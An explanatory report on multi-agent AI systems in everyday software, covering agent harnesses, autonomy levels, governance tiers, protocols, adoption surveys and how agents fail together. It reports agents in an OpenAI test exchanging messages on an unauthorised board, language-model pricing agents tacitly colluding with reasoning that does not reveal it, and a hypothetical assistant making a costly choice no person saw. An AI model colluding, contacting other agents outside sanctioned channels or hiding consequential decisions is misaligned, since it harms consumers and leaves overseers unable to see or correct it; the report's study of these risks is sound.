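# Multi-agent AI in everyday software: how it spreads, how rivalry hastens it, and what oversight it needs

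## What is an AI agent, and when do several agents form one system?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop inside ordinary software. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, searching the web or filling in a form, and returns the results to the model, whose next output determines the next step. Companies sell some agents as separate products, such as agents that write computer code. They also build agents, called embedded agents, into office suites, browsers, accounting programs and customer-service systems, so people who use that software may get an agent without seeking one out. As more agents come into use, they read one another's output, edit the same files and compete for the same appointments, and a maker who has tested each agent alone no longer knows how they will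 behave together.

The word "agent" is older than language models and has no settled definition. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines it as anything that can perceive its environment and act on it, which includes chess engines and self-driving cars. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains that people now largely reserve the term for systems in which the model determines which actions to take and in what order. If a programmer has fixed the sequence of model calls in advance, the system is usually called a "workflow". Some definitions are stricter. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, applies four separate tests of agency. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions.

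### The loop and the parts around the model

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, breaks the loop into three repeated steps: plan how to make progress on the task, act with the tools available, and observe the outcome. The study does not count a system without this loop as an agent. Repeating the steps allows an agent to recover from a bad first attempt. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, gives an example. When a user asks for a fix to some failing tests, the agent may run the tests, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. If a test still fails, the agent uses the new error message in the next round.

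The software that runs the loop is the harness. At each turn, it gives the model a text containing standing instructions, a description of every available tool, the task, and a record of what has happened so far. The model can't access files or websites directly, but its reply may include a request to use a tool. The harness checks that request against the permissions, which define the data the agent may read and the actions it may take. If the request is allowed, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text for the next turn. Anthropic also supplies the loop as a package that other firms can put inside their own applications, so a company that wants an agent in its accounting program doesn't have to write its own harness.

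A language model retains nothing between calls, so *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists memory and tools as the minimum needed to turn a model into an agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three sorts of memory: the text the model is currently processing, a scratchpad for work in progress, and a database that outlasts the task. All three have limits. In Claude Code, each new session starts without the previous conversation, though the harness loads saved notes, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes file. When a long session fills the available space, the harness condenses it into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Denying an agent permission to use the customer database therefore protects it better than an instruction, typed two hours earlier, never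 to touch it.

Writers disagree on what to call these parts. Reid and colleagues call the software that runs the loop the harness and the added tools and memory the scaffold, while others use "harness" for everything except the model. A good harness alone does not make a good agent. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent improvement to training, in which developers reward models for multi-step work whose result a program can check. This method works well for computer code, where errors surface quickly, but poorly for legal work, which a qualified person has to judge, and for long-range planning, where early mistakes compound and there is no known correct answer to check against.

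### One invoice, handled three ways

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice to a small firm. An employee could paste it into a chatbot and ask which account the cost belongs to. The chatbot would answer, and the employee would then find the supplier's record, type in the amounts, and save the entry.

A fixed script could do the typing. Its programmer specifies where on the page to find the invoice number and the total, and which fields to fill. This is cheap and predictable until the supplier changes the layout or the accounting program adds a compulsory field. Then the script stops or enters the wrong data.

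An agent can have the same goal as a script, but it doesn't follow a fixed sequence of steps. Microsoft's business-management software, Business Central, already includes one. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes how the agent watches a mailbox, imports any PDF invoice, extracts the details, looks for the supplier in the firm's records, suggests an account for each line and prepares a draft. Microsoft says the steps "aren't hardcoded". The agent works through the program's screens much as an employee would, using captions and tooltips to select the next action. If the program rejects an entry, the agent uses the error message to try again.

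A human supervisor is involved at several points. When the agent cannot identify the supplier with confidence, it stops and requests help. The supervisor can tell it to create a new supplier record, but that record stays blocked until a person releases it, because many firms confirm a new supplier and its bank account by telephone before they pay anything. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* adds that the agent only makes drafts and never posts an invoice to the accounts without human approval. The agent has its own user account, so the firm's records show which entries came from it, and a supervisor can stop it mid-task. The agent therefore does the clerical work that comes before payment, but does not pay the invoice itself.

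Much of the product is still ordinary automation. A background program collects the mail, skipping messages with more than ten attachments and PDFs of more than ten pages. Products often combine a script and an agent in this way, so whether a product counts as an agent can depend on which part of the job is being considered.

### How much an agent does without asking

An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and they treat it as the developer's choice. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised.

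Their scale has five levels, named after the role left to the user:

1. Operator: the user directs everything and the agent acts on command.
2. Collaborator: user and agent plan and work side by side.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only for a go-ahead at specified risky steps.
5. Observer: the user can watch but does not take part.

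The Payables Agent sits close to the fourth level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea of autonomy levels to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. Labels can mean different things on different scales. Some of those that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects describe the AI's role instead of the user's. There, "consultant" means a system that takes on substantial work only when a person invokes it, which is much less autonomy than Feng and colleagues' third level.

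Anthropic measured how people used this freedom in Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Newer users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance towards stepping in when something goes wrong. These figures come from one company's product, and mostly from programmers. At that time, the software asked for approval of each action by default. According to the current guide, the default for most sessions is now an automatic classifier that reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user.

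### When several agents count as one system

Microsoft warns in its instructions for the invoice agent that if another agent, such as the company's Sales Order Agent, uses the same mailbox, the two can conflict over which one owns an incoming email. Sharing a mailbox can cause this conflict even if the agents never message each other.

Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one in which more than one agent operates and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. Any channel that carries such an effect is a link, whether it is a message, a direct call from one program to another, or a folder that both agents read from and write to. For example, two coworkers may each have an assistant that manages their calendar. One assistant moves a meeting to Thursday. The other finds Thursday full and moves a second meeting, which frees the slot the first assistant was looking for,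 and so on. The two assistants form a multi-agent system under this definition, even though nobody set up a channel between them and each is doing its job.

This definition is wider than some others. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose AI definitions are widely used, separates "AI agents" from "agentic AI". It generally keeps the second term for several *co-ordinated* agents that divide up a task, which would exclude the calendar assistants. The wider definition is more useful for anyone concerned with failures because it includes accidental links, which nobody is watching. In consultations with industry up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that firms rarely connected agents across business functions on purpose, but that different employees' assistants could already interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Agents can also make contact despite deliberate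 attempts to keep them apart. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that in one OpenAI test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

Multi-agent systems take several forms, and the form affects who can fix problems. The cheapest way to have many agents is to run one agent many times. Each copy has its own task and memory, so it counts as a separate agent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the huge cost of training a model over millions of such copies. A thousand copies that process unrelated invoices do not form a system in Reid and colleagues' sense, because no copy affects another. They will still tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of invoice, which is a correlated failure that requires no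 link between them.

A second arrangement puts one agent in charge of specialised helpers. Claude Code can pass part of a job to a subagent, which works in a separate context and returns only a summary. This keeps the coordinator's limited memory free, but the coordinator never receives the detail behind the summary. Many customer-service systems use a simpler version that leaves less room for misunderstanding. A first agent sorts the query and hands the whole conversation to a specialist, so often only one agent is active at a time.

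Agents may also have different principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf they act. For example, a shopper's browser agent may deal with a shop's service agent. Neither owner can inspect the other's instructions, and their interests diverge over matters such as refunds. Yet both agents may run on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that underlies many products. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index relied on one of three model families. Agents with different owners may therefore make the same errors.

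### Three tiers of governance

Once agents affect one another, the practical question is who has the authority to change or stop them. Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds the interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. In a company's IT help desk, for example, agents sort requests, reset passwords and pass harder problems to the right team. The company sets each agent's goals and permissions and can intervene anywhere in the system. If an outside vendor runs the underlying model, the company and the vendor share control.

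Under federated governance, several organisations keep their own agents but accept a common rulebook. For example, sellers on an online marketplace may each use an agent that adjusts prices in response to competitors. Each seller can stop only its own agent, but the marketplace operator can set terms for all the agents, monitor the traffic between them and settle disputes. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which passes through two national air traffic control systems without trouble because both follow shared international rules. Several of their business examples only partly fit this description, because the agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers and those that haggle over freight rates still deal mostly with humans.

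Open environments have no common authority. A personal agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, can check its owner in for a flight or work through an airline's customer-service system, and no register lists whom it may deal with. The owner can switch the agent off and the airline can restrict what its own system will do for strangers, but neither has any power over the other's agent. An organisation that enters an open environment can limit its agent to a few harmless actions or join voluntary schemes for identifying agents and recording their reputation. Reid and colleagues judge the infrastructure for such schemes largely immature.

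The tier depends on where an organisation deploys its agent, and hardly at all on how capable the agent is. It can also change without the organisation noticing. For example, a firm may launch a service agent for human customers and assume it controls the whole system. If a customer then uses an AI browser to deal with the service agent, the system includes an agent the firm does not govern.

### Three claims about where this leads

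The first claim is that agents will become routine parts of the software people use. Reid and colleagues note that the makers of the major office suites are building agent functions into everyday tools, so people with no technical background get agents by default.

The second claim is that rivalry between firms and between states will push agents into use before anyone has finished the safety checks, meaning the tests, reviews and approvals that a system should pass before release or wider use. Hammond and colleagues supply part of the reasoning. They expect agents that act and adapt on their own to have a competitive advantage over systems that keep a human in the loop. If they are right, every approval step puts a careful developer at a disadvantage to a rival that skips it. This argument is about incentives, and it does not establish whether any company has dropped a check for that reason.

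The third claim is that present oversight is not enough. Oversight here means that responsible people can see what agents do, understand it and intervene in time. The help desk, the marketplace and the open internet differ so much in oversight that a single verdict is unlikely to be right for all three. Each of the three claims can also be true or false independently of the others. Agents could spread everywhere after thorough testing, and a badly tested agent might do little damage in a firm that watches it closely and can undo its actions.

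## How do agents get into everyday software, and how far has this gone?

Agents reach people by several routes, and who decides to adopt them depends on the route. A software supplier can add an agent to a suite its customers already pay for. A browser maker can build one into the browser. A firm can buy a specialised agent as a service, and anyone with a computer can install an open-ended one at home. These differences matter for the claim that agents are becoming routine, because accepting an agent that arrives in an update takes far less deliberation than choosing, buying and setting one up.

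### Agents that arrive with an update

On 17 November 2026 Microsoft released a new start screen for Copilot, the AI assistant in its office suite. Spataro (2026), writing for the company in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, explains that the screen combines Chat, which answers quick questions, with Cowork, which takes over a whole piece of work. The user types a request into a single box, and a router automatically picks a model. For more complex work the router may suggest moving from Chat to Cowork, and Copilot transfers the task if the user agrees. Someone who opened the program to ask a question can therefore end up delegating work to an agent by accepting a suggestion.

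Much of what suppliers announce is not yet available to customers. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026), a review of Microsoft's conference by the independent newsletter Office Watch, counted 215 features in 59 announcements. Only 76 were generally available, and most of those were for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rather than Word, Excel or Outlook. Several headline features, including Autopilot, required an early-access programme, an extra licence or both. According to Microsoft's release notes, even a finished Copilot feature goes to some users in each customer organisation before the rest, so one colleague may temporarily have an agent that another lacks.

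Much of the spread still happens through default settings. Spataro notes that staff can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic, within limits their organisation sets. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates*, a blog post from a firm that tracks changes to Microsoft's software, reports that Anthropic's Claude will be on by default in Copilot from 9 December 2026. Administrators who object will have to opt out, so an organisation can accept a change of supplier simply because its administrator never read the notice. This default applies to the model rather than the agent, but suppliers can deliver agents in the same way.

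Agents in the suite also have many opportunities to become accidentally linked through shared files, since Microsoft's customers add 10 billion files to it every week, according to Spataro.

### Browsers, phones and desktops

A browser agent uses websites much as a person does, by clicking, typing and moving from page to page, so a shop doesn't have to build anything for it or agree to its visit. Staufer and colleagues found five products of this kind at the end of 2025, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. They put agents that run directly on a phone or desktop computer in the same group. These agents can work across several apps, including ones whose makers have never dealt with the agent's maker.

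Browser agents were among the most autonomous products in the survey. Staufer and colleagues rated them at the top two of five levels, where the user approves a few risky steps or only watches. Some asked for approval before logging in or paying. Once Comet users had sent a request, they could not easily step in until the agent had finished.

Website owners, meanwhile, have trouble telling agents from people. Of the 30 products in the survey, seven published stable identifying details that a site could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests so that a site could confirm where they came from. For 21 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented policy of disclosing by default that the visitor is an AI. The trade publication Digital Commerce 360 (2026) points out that this complicates fraud detection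 for retailers and leaves them unsure whom to hold responsible when an order goes wrong.

Perplexity argues that if a person may send a human assistant to look at a web page, they may also send software, and that the software need not obey robots.txt, the file in which a site lists what automated visitors should leave alone. Amazon did not accept this and threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. The comparison with a human assistant works well enough for one errand, but it is weaker when a shop receives many such visits, because a human assistant can't be copied a thousand times and shops plan their fraud defences around that limit.

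### Agents that firms buy and agents that people install

A firm with no AI engineers can buy a ready-made agent. Reid and colleagues list several options, including building kits such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, managed services such as OpenAI Presence, and agents made for one line of work, often customer service. Some suppliers send engineers to work inside the customer's firm and fit the agent to its systems.

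HubSpot, which makes marketing and sales software, sells agents that customers set up by filling in the blanks of a prewritten prompt. Staufer and colleagues describe how control shifts after set-up. During set-up, the customer makes nearly every choice, and by default the agent needs approval for its actions. But the customer can have an agent start by itself whenever a record changes, and such an agent can run in the background with nobody approving its actions. HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will find, and customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

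Individuals can adopt agents most easily. Open-ended agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes take almost any request, and Reid and colleagues observe that users can approve them without asking anyone else. In a company, the same agent would need approval from the people responsible for security and legal compliance. Their reviews slow adoption, but they also require someone to ask what the agent could do with access to the mailbox. A person at home may or may not have considered that risk.

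### What the shared protocols do

All these agents have to connect to tools, and some to other agents. Without a common protocol, developers must write a separate connector for each pairing, so ten agents and twenty tools could need 200 connectors. If everyone follows one protocol, each agent and each tool needs only its own adapter, for a total of 30.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, does this for tools. The owner of a tool, such as a customer database, runs a small program, called a server, that lists the actions the tool offers and the inputs each one needs. The agent's harness passes this list to the model and forwards the model's requests for those actions to the server.

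Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, covers messages between agents. An agent's owner publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what the agent can do and how to contact it. Another agent can read the card, agree on a format and hand over a task. A2A has to allow for the receiving agent asking for more information, taking hours or turning the task down, whereas a tool simply runs the action. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical connection from an agent down to its tools, and A2A as the horizontal one between peers.

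In August 2026 A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that already looked after MCP, so no single company controls either protocol. The A2A project reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that firms use it in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for A2A into their cloud services.

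Companies can easily back a protocol, though, so product support is a better guide to what people can use. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of their 30 agents supported MCP and six, all business platforms, supported A2A. According to the AI Agent Index website, 12 of the 13 business platforms supported MCP. Connecting agents to tools was therefore common by then, while connecting agents to each other was mostly an option in business software.

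For payments, merchants also want proof that the buyer agreed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the buyer sign a digital record called a mandate. If the buyer is present, the mandate covers a specific basket and price; if the buyer is away, it sets out in advance what the agent may buy and under what conditions. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a different design that month, in which the agent gives the merchant a payment token limited to one seller and a maximum amount. Either method can show that a purchase stayed within the buyer's limits, but not whether it was sensible or what else the agent agreed to before checkout.

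### Why builders divide the work

The idea of many specialised AI systems working together is older than today's agents. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought developers were producing services, each with a limited task, rather than the single system with long-term goals of its own that much writing on advanced AI had assumed. In his view, a large enough collection of services could do anything a single general system could do, provided that it included services for building new ones. He called this "Comprehensive AI Services" and thought it safer, since a service that gets a narrow job, a fixed budget and a deadline has no need to pursue anything beyond them.

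Builders in 2026 have more ordinary reasons for splitting the work, including control over permissions. Reid and colleagues recommend extending an old rule of office management to agents: whoever starts an important transaction should not also approve it. A firm can follow this rule with two agents that have different permissions, but hardly with one agent that can do everything. Splitting the work can also save time, since a coding agent's helpers can work on different parts of a problem at once. Narrow agents are easier to test, because there are fewer situations to try, and they can be cheaper, because simple jobs can go to a small model. In many firms the division of labour was unplanned and arose because the finance department bought one product and the sales department another.

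Today's agents only partly fit Drexler's picture. Most specialised agents are general models given particular instructions and tools, and the same model often runs both the agent that drafts a payment and the agent that checks it. Users also seem to want generality. OpenClaw attracts people because one assistant will deal with the flights, the calendar and the broken website. A standard objection to Drexler was that every handover between services loses information, so a single agent that handles the whole task will tend to win customers. So far both kinds are in use, narrow agents inside companies and broad ones among individuals, and the two have started to interact.

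### A cancelled flight

Suppose an airline cancels an employee's evening flight home from a work trip. Three agents become involved, and each gets its permissions from somebody different.

| Agent | Who grants its permissions | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller's assistant | The traveller | Read email and calendar, accept a free rebooking, spend up to €200 |
| The airline's service agent | The airline | Look up bookings, offer seats or refunds, issue hotel vouchers |
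| The employer's expenses agent | The employer | Read receipts, compare them with travel policy, approve claims under €250 |

The airline's cancellation notice arrives by email. The assistant reads it, opens the airline's service chat and enters the booking reference and the passenger's surname. The airline asks human passengers for the same two details, so its agent proceeds as if the passenger were typing.

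The airline's agent offers a refund or a seat on a 7:10 flight the next morning. The assistant sees a meeting at eleven in the traveller's calendar and takes the seat. The airline's agent then offers a free room at a partner hotel fourteen kilometres away. The assistant declines it because the transfer would cut the traveller's sleep by an hour, and books a room beside the terminal for €160 on the traveller's card. It forwards the receipt to the expenses agent, which approves the claim because the amount is under the limit and the date matches a cancelled flight on a work trip. The employer repays the money with the next salary.

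The traveller gets a short message confirming a new flight, a hotel booking and a filed claim. It may well be the best service they have ever had. But the employer has paid €160 for a room when the airline had offered one free, and no person saw the offer or the refusal. The voucher appears only in the chat between two agents. The airline has a record of a passenger who declined a hotel, and the employer has a valid receipt.

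Every agent stayed within its permissions. The employer gave the assistant no permissions, yet the assistant's choice cost the employer money. Anyone investigating why would need records from the traveller, the airline and the employer, and would first have to suspect that something was missing. Once someone has thought of the case, any of the three could easily prevent a repeat. The traveller could have the assistant ask before it refuses anything of value, the airline could email its offers to the passenger, or the employer could require every hotel claim to state whether the airline had offered a room.

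If the assistant had delegated the hotel search to a helper, that helper would have needed its own permissions. Reid and colleagues advise that a helper should generally get only some of the permissions of the agent that started it. Here, the helper would have been allowed to search for rooms but not to access the card.

Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents are beginning to use companies' customer services, so most of what the conversation with the airline needs already exists. A chain that continues through an employer's approval system is further off, judging by what firms were doing in mid-2026.

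### What the 2025 AI Agent Index counted

The counts of 30 products above come from the *2025 AI Agent Index*, the fullest public survey of agent products. Staufer and colleagues used language models to help find 95 candidates, and checked their list against other lists and with two experts on China's AI industry. To qualify, a product had to pass all four of their tests of agency. It also had to be significant through any one of three things: public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer prominent in AI safety commitments and similar schemes. And it had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill and suited to general tasks. The 30 products that qualified were 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 business platforms.

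For each product, the team tried to fill in 45 fields, including price, underlying model, approval rules and safety tests. Seven specialists each handled a different group of fields, and a second person checked every entry. They used only public information and did not test the products themselves. Developers had four weeks to send corrections. About 23% responded, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index describes the products as of 31 December 2025.

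Twenty-four of the 30 products in the index came out or received major agent features in 2024 or 2025. This apparent rush of releases partly reflects how the products were selected, since any list of prominent software drawn up at the end of 2025 will include many recent products and updates. The index also counts products rather than users. And because products had to suit general tasks, it leaves out narrow agents, such as those that only process invoices, which are a large part of what suppliers put into everyday software.

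The dependence on three model families is a firmer result. Apart from Chinese developers, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make those families, ran their own models. Nine products let customers choose between providers, which helps a customer who is unhappy with a price rise but doesn't increase the number of providers.

The index has eight safety fields per product, 240 in all, and the team found no public information for 135 of them. AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a summary on the project's website, reports that developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 products with the highest autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Testing the underlying model is not a substitute, because the same model can do much more damage with a payment card and a long memory than in a chat window.

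A blank field in the index may mean that a company tested its agent but didn't publish the results. Business platforms in particular tend to publish security certificates instead of evaluations of how their agents behave. The index therefore measures what an outsider can check, and a firm deciding whether to buy one of these agents can't check much.

### What firms were doing in mid-2026

To understand the buyers' side, Reid and colleagues talked to people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups that sell agents. They found two common patterns, which differ in how much freedom the agent gets.

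Inside firms, agents had fairly wide scope to write code, do multi-step research and arrange meetings. Firms accepted this because a person could review the result, or a program could test it, before it did any harm. In these jobs, the outcome mattered more than how the agent reached it.

Agents that dealt with customers were much more restricted. They turned submitted documents into structured records, or answered questions from a handbook and refused when they found no source for an answer. A bad reply to a customer can damage a company's reputation, and in finance it can also break regulations. Reid and colleagues concluded that it was not yet clear how a flexible, highly autonomous agent would be useful in dealing with customers. They thought start-ups might find out first because they can take more risks, but most of the agent start-ups they knew of were selling tightly limited agents.

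Apart from coding agents that start their own helpers, deliberate coordination among agents remained rare. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen a firm use an explicit protocol to connect agents across business functions, though they expected this to bring efficiencies later.

This seems to conflict with the A2A project's report of firms using its protocol in production, but both could be true if a small number of firms have connected their agents and most have not. The project has every reason to advertise its successes, and an early adopter in a supply chain counts as production use however rare such firms are. Reid and colleagues spoke to a small group, thanking ten people by name for advice on industry practice, and present their findings as a snapshot of a fast-moving market.

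### The forecast and the surveys

In August 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) forecast that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% at the time. Elsewhere in the same announcement, Gartner wrote "up to 40%", a much safer prediction because any lower figure would satisfy it. Gartner also warned against "agentwashing", the practice of calling a simple assistant an agent. Checking the forecast would therefore mean deciding, product by product, which label was right. The announcement was also partly a sales document, in which Gartner told software executives that they had three to six months to settle their strategy or risk falling behind.

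With the year almost over, Gartner's closest figure is for organisations. *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17% of them had deployed agents, while more than 60% expected to do so within two years. It doesn't count applications, so the 17% can't be compared directly with the forecast. If a supplier adds an agent to a widely used accounting program, one more application contains an agent, however many customers leave it switched off. The forecast could therefore come true while most organisations had yet to deploy anything. Still, the 17% shows that use was far from universal, and Gartner adds that most deployments were narrow in scope, which agrees with what Reid and colleagues heard.

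Other surveys' results range from about 1% to 75%, depending on who was asked and what was counted. The highest figure is from Gartner (2025), which surveyed managers of business software at larger organisations. The lowest is from *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) and Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) have newer data, but neither measures agents separately.

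| Survey | Respondents | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, May–June 2025 | 360 IT application leaders, organisations with 250 or more staff | Agents of some form in a pilot, being deployed or deployed | 75% |
| Gartner, 2026 | Technology executives | Organisations that have deployed agents | 17% |
| DSIT, February–May 2025 | 3,500 UK businesses with five or more staff | Agentic AI in use | 7% of AI users, about 1% of all |
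| Statistics Canada, April–May 2026 | 9,251 Canadian businesses | "Virtual agents or chat bots" in use | 28.2% of AI users, about 5% of all |
| ONS, June 2026 | UK businesses with 10 or more staff | Any AI technology, with no category for agents | 35% |

Most of the gap between 75% and 1% comes from what the surveys counted and whom they asked, as they took place within a few months of each other. Gartner included pilots, which are common in large organisations. DSIT asked businesses with five or more employees, including many that saw no use for AI of any kind. In the same Gartner survey, only 15% of respondents were considering, piloting or deploying agents that work without human oversight.

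Official figures for AI in general are steadier. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts American business use at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. In the European Union, 20% of businesses with ten or more staff used AI in 2025, according to figures from the EU's statistics agency in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Comparisons with earlier American figures need care because, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), the survey broadened its question in November 2025 from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function.

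Firms that use AI often use it lightly. In Britain, only 10% of the businesses that used AI in June 2026 described their use as extensive. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of American firms with AI used it in three business functions or fewer. It also found that 18% of firms used AI but that these firms accounted for 32% of employment, so adoption looks higher when firms are weighted by their number of employees. About 117,000 businesses answered the survey, but they were only around one in ten of those asked.

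Embedded agents are hard to detect with any of these surveys. DSIT's interviewers asked to speak to the person responsible for technology, and DSIT acknowledges that this misses AI that staff use without telling anyone. Such use could be considerable, since 55% of employees in the British statistics reported using AI for work or education in mid-2026, compared with 35% of businesses. An agent inside an accounting program is even easier to overlook, because the manager who answers the survey may see it as just part of the program. Statistics Canada plans to publish new business statistics on AI from 2027. To measure the spread of agents, a survey would have to separate them from chatbots, ask about agents inside software the firm already owns, and ask whether anyone has switched them on.

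## How can agents that work well alone fail together?

Two agents can each do what their owners want and still produce a result that neither owner wants, even if neither agent is faulty. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. In conflict, agents whose goals differ but overlap miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation between agents that ought to compete. All three can happen without an attacker, although hostile instructions can also spread through the links between agents.

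### Miscoordination and conflict

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an office where one agent processes a new employee's paperwork, a second opens the computer accounts and a third sets up the pay. All three share the goal of having the employee start work on the right day. If the first agent passes on a start date of 03/04, an accounts agent that follows the American convention will have the accounts ready on 4 March, while a payroll agent that follows the British one will start the salary on 3 April. Each agent would pass a test on its own, because each reading is correct under its own convention.

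Hammond and colleagues deliberately produced a failure of this kind. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. The training suited each model to its own country, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies of the base model without the extra training failed in two.

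Agents with identical goals can usually fix this by talking. One announces what it will do and the others adapt, and none has a reason to lie. The difficulty is noticing that they need to coordinate, and the payroll agent has no reason to suspect this when the date looks normal.

Talking helps much less in a conflict. Hammond and colleagues describe an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Office assistants might do the same with meeting rooms. If every team's assistant holds four rooms just in case, the building looks fully booked while many rooms stand empty. All the teams would be better off if each held one room, but a team that holds back alone gets nothing.

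In a 2024 experiment summarised by Hammond and colleagues, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on three shared-resource problems: fishing in a lake, grazing on common land and limiting pollution. Even with the most advanced models, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more.

Private information causes conflict too. Suppose a buyer's agent may pay up to €100 and a seller's agent may accept anything above €90. Any price in between suits both, but neither knows the other's limit. Each can therefore gain by opening with a tough demand, and sometimes both hold out until the sale falls through. They could avoid this by revealing their limits, but whoever does so first lets the other push the price to that limit. Making each agent more loyal to its owner wouldn't help, since both were already loyal.

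### Collusion between sellers

Customers depend on sellers not cooperating over prices. When the same sellers set prices repeatedly, they can collude without exchanging messages, which economists call tacit collusion.

Suppose two online shops sell the same cable to 100 customers a day, and the cable costs each shop €10. Customers buy from the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices match. At €16, each shop earns €300 a day. A shop that cuts its price to €15 takes every customer and earns €500. If the rival drops to €11 the next day and the first shop has to match it, each earns €50. The cut earned the first shop an extra €200, but each day of the price war costs it €250, and the faster the rival reacts, the less the shop gains from the cut. A program that tries out prices and keeps the profitable ones can therefore settle on €16 without being told to collude.

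Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed this in 2020 with simple learning programs. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes how pairs of these programs, given only their own record of past profits, learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices, and then both returned to the high one. The punishment is important evidence because high prices alone could mean that the programs had not learned to compete.

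Something similar seems to have happened at German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from 2017. According to a 2020 study that Hammond and colleagues cite, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* adds that margins there rose only after both stations had adopted the software. If the software had merely been better at estimating demand, a lone adopter should have gained too, which suggests that the increase came from the interaction between the two programs.

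Those programs were not language models. The evidence on language models comes from simulated markets, where Fish and colleagues ran the first well-known experiment. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that their agents reached high prices and profits without being told to collude, and that small differences in how the instructions were worded changed how high the prices went. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they avoided price cuts partly because a rival might retaliate.

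Newer models do this too. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers, and at least one kept prices above the competitive level in both. They also found that reading a model's stated reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard, because the model whose reasoning best matched how it set prices still charged too much.

The effect is fragile, though. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical agents that valued future profits kept prices high, but pairing unlike agents weakened the collusion. Telling the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, brought prices down to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the sellers' cost and lower than ordinary competition would predict. A seller could therefore prevent the problem with a one-sentence instruction, but earns more by leaving it out. Most of these experiments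 also have only two sellers, and both theory and laboratory work with people indicate that collusion is harder to sustain with more.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Within a single firm, the more common worry is error. Many agent systems are chains, in which each step works on the result of the step before. Suppose an insurance claim goes through twenty steps and each step is right 98% of the time. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so a chain of good agents gets about one claim in three wrong. For the whole chain to be right 99% of the time, each step would need to be right about 99.95% of the time.

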